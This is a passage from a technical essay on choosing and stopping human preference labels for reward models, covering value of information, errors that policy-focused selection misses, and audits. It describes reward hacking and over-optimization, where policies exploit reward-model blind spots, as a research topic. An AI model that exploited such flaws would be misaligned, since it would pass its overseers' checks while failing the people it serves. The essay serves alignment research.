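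The training preferences were synthetic, but 13 people ranked some of the resulting responses. On average, they ranked the new method's responses about as highly as those from training on all the correct labels, though the latter came first more often. The method is also accuracy-focused, because it chooses the labels expected to correct the largest errors, whether or not the corrections would change the policy.

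### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is to stop when no single label is worth more than it costs. Boutilier and colleagues suggest such a threshold, and Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, describe an algorithm that stops when no measurement has a positive net value. They also point out that recalculating the value of every possible measurement can use more resources than making one. Their version recalculates only the values likely to affect the next choice, which saved considerable computation with little loss of reward.

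This rule stops too early when labels are useful only together, as in the A and B example. Bıyık and colleagues stop when the best question's information gain falls below its cost, and they prove that this is optimal for their objective, total information minus total cost. The proof does not apply to EVOI, which can be zero for one label and positive for two. Their rule also requires the developer to express the cost of a label in bits.

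The value of perfect information, which is the most that any set of labels can be worth, provides a check on stopping too early:

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\pi G(\pi)\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[G(\pi)\right]$$

If this limit is below the price of the cheapest label, the developer can stop without considering blocks or lookahead. In the A and B example the limit is 2.0, so at 0.10 per label, buying 20 or more labels cannot make a profit. If a single label is worth less than its price but perfect information is worth more, the developer should check blocks of labels before stopping. An estimate of the limit based on a short list of candidate policies may be too low, because a missing policy could be the best one under some reward functions.

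All these values must cover the whole time the developer will use the policy. An improvement of 0.001 per conversation adds up to 1,000 over a million conversations, so a label that looks worthless in one test may still be worth collecting.

A developer who wants a worst-case guarantee can instead stop when minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. Setting the tolerance slightly above zero can avoid many questions, because later answers may only prove that the policy is already good, as they mostly did in Regan and Boutilier's experiments.

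| Stop when | What the stop certifies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No single label is worth its price | One more label would not pay for itself | The posterior and the assumed accuracy of answers |
| Perfect information is worth less than the cheapest label | No further labels about the reward would pay for themselves | The posterior and a complete set of policies |
| Minimax regret is below the tolerance | The policy is within the tolerance of the best one | The true reward function still being in the feasible set |

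None of these rules certifies that the reward model is accurate, even if minimax regret has reached zero. Each certificate also applies only to the environment and available policies used in the calculation. If either changes, the developer has to recalculate the value of further labels.

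## Errors that these criteria cannot detect

A developer can follow any of these stopping rules and end up with a good policy but a reward model that is still badly wrong in places. Some of these errors are behaviour-neutral, so correcting them would not change the current policy. Others already make the policy worse, but the calculation misses them because every reward function it includes contains the same mistake.

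### Four kinds of error

Let $\delta(s)$ be the reward model's score for state $s$ minus the true reward there. Together, these errors change the predicted difference in return between two policies by

$$\sum_s \left[f_{\pi_1}(s) - f_{\pi_2}(s)\right]\delta(s)$$

A policy-focused criterion can miss four kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Effect on the current policy | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
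| Reward in a situation that no candidate policy reaches | The pear | None | When a new policy can reach it |
| Reward that all candidate policies collect equally | The cherry | None | When a new policy can avoid it |
| Wrong ranking below the top choice | Second- and third-best routes in the wrong order | None | When the top choice is unavailable |
| Mistake that every sampled reward function shares | A missing feature | Possibly large | Possibly already |

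In the earlier food-collecting gridworld, the reward model gives the cherry 3 points, and the two good routes both include the cherry and return 8 and 5. If the person is allergic to cherries and the cherry's true value is −6, the routes return −1 and −4. The robot still picks the better route, but the person would prefer it to stay in its dock. A question about the cherry has no value unless the developer includes staying in the dock among the possible policies.

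A reward model can identify the best option but rank the others wrongly. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes with true returns of 10, 6 and 2, and the reward model predicts 10, 2 and 6. The robot takes the best route, so the error does not reduce its return. If roadworks close that route, the robot takes the route worth 2 instead of the one worth 6 and loses 4 points. Zhao and Jun's objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* concerns the same error in rankings of language model responses.

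### Mistakes that every sampled reward function shares

EVOI uses the posterior to predict the answers and to find the best policy after each answer. If no reward function in the posterior includes a certain feature, no answer can change the calculated best policy to one that takes that feature into account. The current policy may be losing a lot of reward while every question that could reveal the problem has an EVOI of zero.

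*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a simulated pandemic with a hand-written reward that omits the political cost of lockdowns. A policy trained on this reward keeps strict restrictions in place even when few people are infected.

The same omission would defeat a policy-focused criterion. Suppose a developer considers two reward functions equally likely. They weigh health against the economy differently, and both leave out political cost. The returns might be:

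| Policy | Return under reward function 1 | Return under reward function 2 | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict restrictions | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Light restrictions | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Strict restrictions are better under both reward functions, so EVOI and minimax regret are zero. Once the political cost is included, strict restrictions return only 2 or 1, and the true regret is 3 or 5. IDRL might still select a query, because it is uncertain how much better strict restrictions are, but the expected information would be about health and the economy.

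Even a direct comparison of the two policies may not help. Suppose people say they prefer light restrictions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this answer has a probability of 5% if reward function 1 is correct and 27% if reward function 2 is correct. One such answer raises the probability of reward function 2 from 50% to 85%, and ten make it almost certain. But strict restrictions are better under both reward functions, so the policy does not change. The developer could notice that people keep giving answers that are unlikely under the model, but EVOI does not include that check.

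Sampled reward functions can share a mistake for other reasons. Those that use the same lower layers of a neural network all lack the features those layers fail to represent. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, every reward function fitted to their labels will probably favor confident answers too. A small sample can also leave out the true reward function by chance. If it has a posterior probability of 1%, five random samples will miss it 95% of the time.

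Omitting features from a reward can do great harm. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about agents whose reward covers only some of what people value. Under certain conditions, including a form of diminishing returns, the best outcome according to the incomplete reward can be arbitrarily bad according to the true one. This is because the agent gains by giving up any amount of what the reward omits for even a tiny improvement in what it includes.

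Experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that looking for disagreement within the model is a poor way to find such mistakes. The researchers started with hand-written rewards that led to bad policies in four simulated tasks. In one method, simulated labellers compared pairs of runs from the current policy, and the pairs chosen were those with the most uncertain predictions. This method often failed to learn an adequate correction, even from many comparisons. The researchers' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), compares the current policy with a reference policy supplied by the developer, such as one that imitates past human decisions. PBRR matched or beat every alternative they tried in all four tasks.

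PBRR also fits the correction differently, but this does not explain the whole advantage. When the researchers gave the uncertainty-based method the same fitting procedure, it still learned less from each comparison in every task except traffic control. The uncertainty-based method did not calculate EVOI, so this result is only indirect evidence about policy-focused criteria.

### The pear on a new map

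An error that has no effect on the current task can become harmful when the task changes. Suppose the pear is worth +2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 0.8. On the original map, no policy that could be best goes near the pear, so asking about it has a value of 0.

On a new map, the robot passes the pear and can take it or leave it at no extra cost. The robot takes it, because 0.8 is better than nothing. With a perfect answer, the robot would take a good pear and leave a bad one:

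$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$$

The answer would therefore have been worth 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. This equals the 10% chance of avoiding a loss of 10.

A developer who is still collecting labels can recalculate for the new map and ask about the pear before the robot sets out. The criterion fails only if the labelling budget has run out, or if someone uses the reward model on the new map without recalculating.

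When the robot brings back a bad pear, the person sees it and can complain. If the probability of a good pear were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the pear's expected value would be −0.4, and the robot would leave it. A perfect answer would have been worth 1.6, since the person would probably have liked the pear. But nothing would prompt them to complain, because they would never see it.

This asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates is known as the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that it remains even if learners choose the bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it. Suppose a behaviour is worth 0 and its first rating is equally likely to be +1 or −1. After +1, the policy repeats the behaviour and receives nine more ratings, which bring the average down to about 0.1. After −1, it receives only one more, which brings the average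 up to about −0.5. The average estimate across the two cases is −0.2, although the ratings themselves are unbiased.

EVOI offers some protection against this because it assigns value to asking about behaviour that looks bad but might turn out to be the best. A rule that selects only questions about the current policy's behaviour lacks this protection.

### How a sensible learner can keep a false belief

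A learner can make the best decision at every step and still end up with a false belief. *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 1997) describes an example from economics that Rothschild analysed in 1974. An impatient seller can charge one of two prices but doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. Trying the price that looks worse costs money, so the seller eventually settles on one price, and with some probability it is the less profitable one.

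A developer who pays for labels faces the same risk. In the earlier example of policies A and B, if two labellers who are each right 80% of the time both answer H1, the probability of H1 rises from 0.6 to 0.96. Perfect information is then worth 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. If a label costs 0.25, the developer is right to stop, but there is still a 4% chance that B is better by 5 points.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, generalized this result. They showed that beliefs converge under general conditions, though not necessarily to the truth, and that incomplete learning is sometimes the best strategy. They also found, as Smith and Sørensen explain, that when there are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many actions, an optimal action that yields no information exists only in special cases. This last result offers little reassurance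 to a developer who stops buying labels, because stopping is such an action.

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, show how a myopic seller can stop learning before finding the best price. In one example, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance, so the customer's decision tells the seller nothing about which is right. If the seller thinks the second formula is two-thirds likely to be right, a price of 1 maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. The seller's beliefs don't change after the sale or refusal, so they keep charging 1. They lose about 8% of the best possible revenue if the first formula is right and 6% if the second is.

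The seller learns only from the prices they charge, but a developer can ask about a pear that the robot never collects. The developer is ignorant about the pear because of which questions were chosen, so a different selection rule can remove that ignorance.

Game theory has a related concept, the self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Players may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes, but they never see evidence of this.

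RLHF can reach a similar state, where the policy is the best one according to the reward model, and the reward model correctly predicts how people judge the policy's behaviour. New labels on current behaviour then keep matching the reward model's predictions, however wrong it is about other behaviour.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique*, distinguish this from a false belief that leads a policymaker to try something new. The results of the new policy provide evidence against the belief. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium get no such evidence unless they experiment enough with actions they would not normally take. In the pear example, the robot produces this evidence by taking the pear but not by leaving it.

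### When an undetected error is harmless

A policy-focused criterion is meant to ignore harmless errors. Regan and Boutilier write that they often want to avoid eliciting parts of a reward function. Using their rule, they found provably optimal policies with 67.8% of the original reward uncertainty remaining.

Shang and colleagues provide a similar defence for policy training, because they prove that some reward errors have almost no effect on the result. Both defences depend on three conditions:

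- The task stays the same. A different environment changes how often each policy visits each state.
- The policy class stays the same. A more capable system can follow policies that were not available before.
- The optimization pressure stays the same. Longer or stronger training can find policies that earlier training did not reach.

If any of these changes, an error that cancelled out before may start to affect which policy looks best.

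No error of any importance is harmless for every possible policy. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A claim that an error is harmless must therefore specify a limited set of policies.

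The guarantee for PBRR covers only two policies, the trained policy and the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired reward is then unhackable for that pair. The proof assumes error-free labels based on regret for every pair of runs that the two policies could produce, whereas the experiments used noisy labels based on total reward.

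The result by Shang and colleagues shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken as training continues. Suppose a reward model is wrong only about a certain set of responses. In their simplified setting, these errors change the policy's probabilities by at most $\epsilon$ up to training time $T$ if the starting policy gives the whole set a probability of no more than

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

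Here $\Delta$ is the largest error, and $B$ is the size of the largest response feature vector. With $\Delta = 2$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about one in 2.2 million for $T = 1$ and one in 49 billion for $T = 2$, so doubling the training time in this example makes the condition about 22,000 times stricter. The errors may still be harmless when the condition fails, but this proof no longer guarantees it.

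### Changing the task

A reward model can match the true reward closely in one environment and fail in another. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward model directly to the true rewards that an expert policy received in a simple gridworld. Its predictions were close to the true rewards on data from that environment. In one altered environment, however, an agent following the reward model would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and earned a true return of zero. In another, the predictions were badly distorted, but the reward model still produced a good policy.

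Low average error provides little protection because the error in a rare state can still be large. If a state makes up 0.1% of the data, an error of 10 there adds only 0.01 to the average. But if a new policy spends half its time in that state, the error in its estimated reward would average 5 points per step. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in that state, the developer would need an average error below 0.0001.

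In 2024, Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. Penalizing the policy for moving away from a reference policy does not fully solve the problem.

### Training a new policy on the same reward model

Reward models can fail even when the task stays the same. McKinney and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from random starting points, with the same learning algorithm and environment. The labels were simulated, so the researchers could evaluate the original and new policies under the true reward.

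One experiment in a simulated running task varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of labelling but kept the number of comparisons the same. When the original policies trained for eight million steps in total instead of one million, they did better, but the new policies did worse.

This is probably because a better original policy produces fewer examples of bad behaviour. In the eight-million-step run that McKinney and colleagues examined, most of the labelled clips already had high true rewards. These labels gave little information about how to improve the clumsy, random behaviour that a new policy starts with. The one-million-step data covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. Extra training did not make failures significantly more common in the small environments that the researchers also tested, so the effect may depend on the task.

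One of those small environments had two rooms connected by a narrow doorway, and the agent earned rewards for staying in the inner room. The original policies usually stayed there, so the labels often gave too little information about the outer room. When the reward model was a single neural network, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network sometimes gave very high scores to unvisited states, and new policies could learn to seek out those states. As with the pear, the original policy never acted on these errors.

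Averaging five networks reduced these false high scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The averaging hardly affected the original policies, so a developer who tested only those would not have seen the benefit.

PBRR did better in this kind of test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the repaired rewards to train new policies with different random seeds in the traffic, pandemic and insulin-dosing tasks. The new policies were near-optimal after the usual amount of training. The researchers used only three seeds, so they could easily have missed a failure that occurs in one run out of five.

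### Optimizing harder

In the standard study of over-optimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained policies on less accurate reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually reduce performance under the gold model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the gold model's scores and those of the imperfect models grew predictably with the strength of optimization.

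With best-of-N sampling, a rare reward-model error can affect most outputs. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but the reward model scores it above every good response. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one is such a response is 1.6%. With 1,000 candidates, it is 63%. If returning a bad response loses 5 points, the same reward model produces an average loss of 0.08 points with 16 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000.

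Later work shows that the problem extends beyond the methods of 2022. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports over-optimization in RLHF, direct preference optimization and systems that only select among finished responses. Over-optimization can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label data for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured optimization effort by how far the policy moved from its starting point. Beyond a certain distance, true performance can level off or fall. Their formula relating distance to true performance explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, for best-of-N sampling and for a method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly.

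More capable systems can also exploit a flaw more effectively. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites experiments in which more capable agents often scored higher than less capable ones on a faulty reward but lower on the true reward. But larger models are not always worse. In the study by Gao and colleagues, policy size had little effect across the two sizes tested. In a study of methods that train directly on preferences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with a billion.

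The PBRR experiments tested longer training as well as new policies. When training ran much longer than it had during the reward repair, performance improved in the pandemic task, did not decline in the traffic task, and eventually got worse in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training a new policy for about as long as policies were trained during the repair.

### Evidence about policy-focused selection itself

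Most of these results concern reward models in general, not policy-focused ways of choosing labels. McKinney and colleagues picked pairs of clips at random. The over-optimization studies examined the effects of training effort, data and model size. They show that a reward model can fail under new conditions, but not that policy-focused selection makes failure more likely.

IDRL provides some direct evidence for the defence. In its simpler version, Lindner and colleagues train the final policy on the finished reward model instead of keeping one that developed alongside it. The low regret in the corridor tasks therefore shows that a reward model built from policy-focused labels can be used to train a good policy for the same task. They did not test this in other environments, and they acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best method there.

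PBRR comes closest to a test under changed conditions. It bases its questions on what the current policy does but does not estimate how much an answer would improve the policy. The insulin result shows that a reward repaired this way can fail under longer training. Without a similar test of rewards learned from random or accuracy-focused labels, it is unclear whether the choice of questions contributed to the failure.

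Policy-focused selection could make retraining failures more common, because it concentrates labels on a few states, and concentrated data may have caused the failures in the running task. It could instead make them less common, because IDRL's first questions in the corridor tasks covered early behaviour, which a new policy also has to learn from.

A direct test would start with three equal-sized sets of labels, one chosen for its expected effect on the policy, one for reward model accuracy, and one at random, and fit a reward model to each. It would then freeze the reward models and train new policies on them, first under the original conditions, then in a changed environment, and finally for much longer than before. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

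## Setting labels aside for errors that do not yet affect behaviour

A developer who wants to catch these errors has to pay for labels that a policy-focused criterion would not select, which leaves fewer for improving the current policy. Hu and colleagues argue against this with the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks. The overseer advises it not to harm humans, and they suggest the query may have been wasted because the robot still has not learned how to grasp a block.

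The efficiency argument for focused questions has merit. A label about grasping helps the robot straight away, while questions drawn from all its past behaviour include good behaviour only by chance. Wider questions also lowered performance in the paper's tests, described earlier. When simulated labellers gave feedback throughout training, the focused method often learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, and it scored higher on a running task for a four-legged robot.

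But this argument is mainly about when to ask for feedback. Advice about harm is of little use to a robot that can barely move its arm, but becomes important once the robot can swing that arm near people. The developer can safely postpone asking about harm only if they still have labels left by then and remember to use them for this.

### Including future conditions in the calculation

The simplest remedy is to keep EVOI but calculate it over more than the present task. Let $e$ stand for a set of conditions, such as a map, a range of available policies or an amount of training, and let $p(e)$ be its probability. If the developer can train a separate policy for each set of conditions, the value of a query is

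$$\text{EVOI}_{\text{future}}(q) = \sum_e p(e)\,\text{EVOI}_e(q)$$

If one policy has to serve in all the conditions, the developer should first average the returns over them and then calculate a single EVOI.

The question about the pear was worth 0 on the original map and 1.0 on the new one. If the new map has a 5% chance of coming into use, the question is worth 0.05 per trip. It is worth 0.01 if the chance is 1%, and 0.2 if the chance is 20%. With a 5% chance and a price of 0.10 per label, the question would not be worth asking for one trip, but it would be for three. These values assume a 10% chance that the pear is bad. If that chance were 1%, the question would be worth only 0.1 on the new map, and 0.005 per trip when the new map has a 5% chance of coming into use.

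Both guesses are hard to make. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) suggests a way to avoid overconfidence in the second. In its example, a designer tests a robot only in places without lava. A reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the robot should treat them as equally likely. By the same reasoning, labels that only helped to choose a route on the original map should leave the pear's value uncertain.

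Waiting can be better than asking for a label now if the developer will hear about any map change before the robot sets out. Asking now gives an expected gain of 0.05 minus 0.10 for the label, a net loss of 0.05. If the developer keeps one label in reserve, the 0.10 is deducted only if the map changes, so the expected net gain is 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.10) = 0.045. A reserve does not help if the change comes without warning.

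The same calculation can account for the chance that optimization becomes stronger later. In the earlier best-of-N example, a rare error caused an average loss of 0.08 points with 16 candidates and 3.2 with 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that the developer will later switch from 16 candidates to 1,000, correcting the error is worth about 0.39 points per response, compared with 0.08 if the developer is certain to stay at 16.

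Developers can also use software to search for revealing conditions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates environments for its questions. It repeatedly adjusts the environment, draws several possible reward functions from its current probability distribution and finds the best behaviour for each. It then asks the person to compare the two behaviours that should reveal most about the reward. For a delivery robot, it might turn a patch of grass into gravel to see which surface the person prefers. In simulations and a user study, this method produced more accurate rewards with fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported less mental effort.

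The method can change only settings its developers have made adjustable, such as wind strength or the positions of objects on a table. It also ignores how likely each environment is, so it may generate questions about one that will never occur. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He, 2021) instead looks for environments where the current reward is likely to cause bad behaviour and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly.

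### Asking about the reward itself

A reward function that works well in one environment may still be wrong about everything except the best option there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights for a user called Alice. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the reward function finished. Later, the program buys an overnight flight because she never had a reason to add a penalty for those.

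In their method, Alice chooses between reward functions instead. One question compares two reward functions that both ignore stops but weigh price and overnight travel differently. Optimizing the first would lead to buying a $6 overnight flight, and optimizing the second would lead to buying an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, so a criterion based only on finding the best choice in this environment would give no reason to compare them. Her answer shows that she dislikes overnight flights enough to pay more to avoid them.

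Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a flight-buying task and a small navigation task, with simulated users who answered 20 questions, and measured regret in 100 unseen environments. Even with randomly chosen questions, asking users to pick from a few reward functions at a time led to lower regret after about five questions than having them pick once from the whole set. Choosing the questions by information gain lowered regret substantially further. Information gain favours questions that make the reward estimate more accurate, which reduced regret here because the tests covered many environments.

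When the method wrongly assumed that the true reward did not depend on combinations of features, it became confident in the wrong reward and regret stayed high. It also cannot learn about a feature missing from the training environment, such as the lava. The tests assumed that people choose as accurately among many reward functions as among a few, which nobody had checked.

### Inventing behaviour to ask about

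A developer can also ask about behaviour that no policy has yet produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their method ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to create imaginary clips, which a person labels as good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues would have preferred to choose clips by their value of information in the environment where the agent will eventually work, but they assume that nobody knows that environment in advance. They use four substitutes:

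- Clips with a high predicted reward can expose behaviour that the reward model overrates.
- Clips with a low predicted reward add examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data often lacks.
- Clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees show where the labels so far leave the answer open.
- Clips unlike any labelled so far can expose errors that all the models share.

In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and later started in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Reward models trained only on labels of behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Some of the first high-reward clips went past the goal because the reward model wrongly assigned high reward to continuing in the same direction. The labels corrected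 this error before it affected the agent's behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that conditions changed greatly between training and use. When they tested the agents under the training conditions instead, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse, because it had used labels to prepare for a change that did not occur.

The most useful kind of clip depended on the task. Leaving out low-reward clips hurt performance most in a car-racing game, where the car rarely left the road unless the method searched for such cases. In the navigation task, leaving out high-disagreement clips was the only omission that made a difference. Unrealistic clips helped in the navigation task, but in the racing game they could be hard to interpret, and clips that the car could actually produce worked better.

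The labellers in these tests were simulated. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used real people to teach an agent to collect apples without falling off a cliff. Contractors spent 160 hours safely exploring the environment to provide data for the environment model, but only 10 hours giving feedback on imaginary clips, including two on clips with very high or very low predicted rewards. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning.

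Most of the human time therefore went into making imaginary clips possible. A developer can reuse the environment model for other tasks, which spreads that effort across them. Creating unusual cases for a language model may take much less work, because a prompt and a response are just text. The harder problem there is deciding which of the countless possible texts are worth a person's time.

### Treating unknown side effects as forbidden

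Another approach reduces the risk of leaving questions unasked. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot treats each of these changes as forbidden until the person allows it.

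The robot asks only about changes that would be part of the best route under some set of permissions. It ignores a box and a door that no such route would affect, much as a policy-focused criterion ignores the pear. But if building work later makes the ignored box the only obstacle on the best route, the robot still will not move it without permission, whereas a robot with an ordinary reward model would act on its initial guess.

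This protection may force the robot to take a slow route or give up. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers try to find a permitted route, or prove that none exists, by asking the person as few questions as possible. In one example, the first of two routes requires changes 1 and 2, and the second requires changes 1 and 3. The person has a 50% chance of allowing change 1 and a 60% chance of allowing each of the others.

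Asking about change 1 first is best here, and takes 1.7 questions on average. Both routes include that change, so if the person refuses it, which happens half the time, the robot can stop at once. A rule that picks the route most likely to be allowed, and asks first about the change on it most likely to be allowed, takes 2.24 questions on average. The question about change 1 is useful, unlike the one about the cherry, because this robot can decide not to go at all.

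In simulated buildings with up to 14 carpets, the researchers' faster rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible plan. Computing that plan took about 41 seconds per question in the largest of these buildings. The rules assume that permission for one change reveals nothing about the others, and they need a complete list of things that might matter. If a robot's list includes doors but not the cat, the robot could get permission to open a door and let the cat out.

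### Test questions for a trained system

The methods so far use labels to improve the reward or to get permission. A developer can also use labels to test a finished system. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, where the examiner needs to learn only whether the candidate is fit to drive, not everything about them.

They call a robot aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, and $\Phi_a$ and $\Phi_b$ are the expected feature totals after a best action $a$ and a worse action $b$. A robot whose reward weights are $w'$ passes if

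$$w'^{\top}(\Phi_a - \Phi_b) > 0$$

for every such pair of actions in every state. Many of these conditions are redundant, so a short test can cover them all. In a small island world, the robot had to reach a goal quickly without entering the water, and two questions were enough. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred land to water.

The test assumes that the robot always acts optimally for some reward function and uses the same features as the person. A tester who can only watch the robot's actions can never be certain, because it might act differently the next time. When the person cannot write down their reward function, the developer first has to collect preferences and build the test from them. In a simulated driving task, one test with six questions, selected from 100 preferences given by a simulated person, had perfect accuracy.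 A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate.

A test for one environment can still pass a robot that is wrong about the pear, because the robot behaves optimally there. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. But each question requires the robot's complete policy in a specially constructed environment, and the tester must already know the true reward, so the result is far from a practical test of a language model.

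A developer budgeting for human feedback can reuse test labels. The robot answers the test, so the developer can give the same test to each new version without paying people again. Human comparisons used to check reward models can also be reused, as long as the developer never trains on them.

### Random audits

All these methods depend on someone, or some model, having an idea of where to look. A random audit does not. The developer draws cases at random from a defined collection, has people label them, and looks for disagreements with the reward model. If an error affects a fraction $\epsilon$ of the cases, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ labels is

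$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

An error that occurs in 0.1% of cases has a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 labels, a 63% chance in 1,000 and a 95% chance in about 3,000. If 3,000 labels reveal no errors, the developer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

A targeted audit needs far fewer labels if the target is right. Suppose all the errors fall within 1% of the cases, such as questions about drug doses, and the error rate within that group is 10%. Labelling 29 cases from the group then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the errors are somewhere else, labelling those 29 cases will reveal none of them.

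A larger sample does not help if it still excludes the situation where the error occurs. An audit of the robot's trips on the original map will never include a pear, and an audit of a language model's current responses will miss a bad response that the model does not yet give. The developer can widen the sample by adding responses from earlier models, other companies' models and policies trained for longer, as well as invented cases like those in ReQueST.

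Labellers' mistakes increase the number of labels an audit needs. If people are wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 labels will produce about 50 false alarms and, at the 0.1% rate, about one real error. Asking a second person about each disagreement takes about 51 more labels and leaves two or three false alarms. If people notice the error only half the time, the chance of finding it with 1,000 labels falls from 63% to 39%. An audit cannot find a mistake that all the labellers share.

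Better reward models reduce the need for audits but do not remove it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that combining several reward models, or averaging their parameters, makes them more reliable when conditions change but still leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit.

### Dividing 10,000 labels

How many labels to set aside depends on what they would otherwise achieve. Suppose that $n$ policy-focused labels leave a loss of $100/\sqrt{n}$ points, so that 10,000 labels leave a loss of 1.0 and 2,500 leave a loss of 2.0. The reward model also has one hidden error, which affects 0.1% of the cases in an audit. There is a 5% chance that conditions will change, and the error would then cost 20 points. Assume that finding the error once is enough to fix it. With $x$ audit labels, the expected loss is

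$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}000 - x}} + 0.05 \times 20 \times 0.999^x$$

Without an audit, this comes to 2.00. It falls to 1.42 with 1,000 audit labels and reaches its lowest value, 1.24, with about 2,600. With 5,000 it is back up to 1.42. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best number of audit labels | Expected loss without an audit | Expected loss with the best audit |
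|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,600 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Conditions have a 0.5% chance of changing | 600 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Conditions have a 20% chance of changing | 3,700 | 5.00 | 1.36 |
| The error affects 0.01% of audit cases | 2,500 | 2.00 | 1.93 |
| A targeted audit raises the error's share to 1% | 500 | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| The audit excludes the error's situation | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the chance of a change is below about 0.25%, the developer should not audit at all. For an error one-tenth as common, the best number of audit labels is almost the same, but those labels achieve very little. A well-targeted audit of 500 labels does better than a random audit of 2,600.

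A developer is rarely sure where to look for errors, so it makes sense to combine random audits with labels aimed at a suspected problem area. Suppose the developer has 2,600 random labels and moves 500 of them to a suspected area where 1% of cases would show the error. This increases the chance of finding the error if the suspicion is at least 40% likely to be right. The 10,000 labels would then consist of 7,400 for improving the policy, 2,100 for random audits and 500 for the suspected area. If the suspicion is weaker, all 2,600 should stay random.

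The calculation leaves out several things that could change the split. Fixing an error may take hundreds of labels, which would have to come from the same budget. Policy-focused labels may also reveal some hidden errors by chance, which would reduce the need for an audit.

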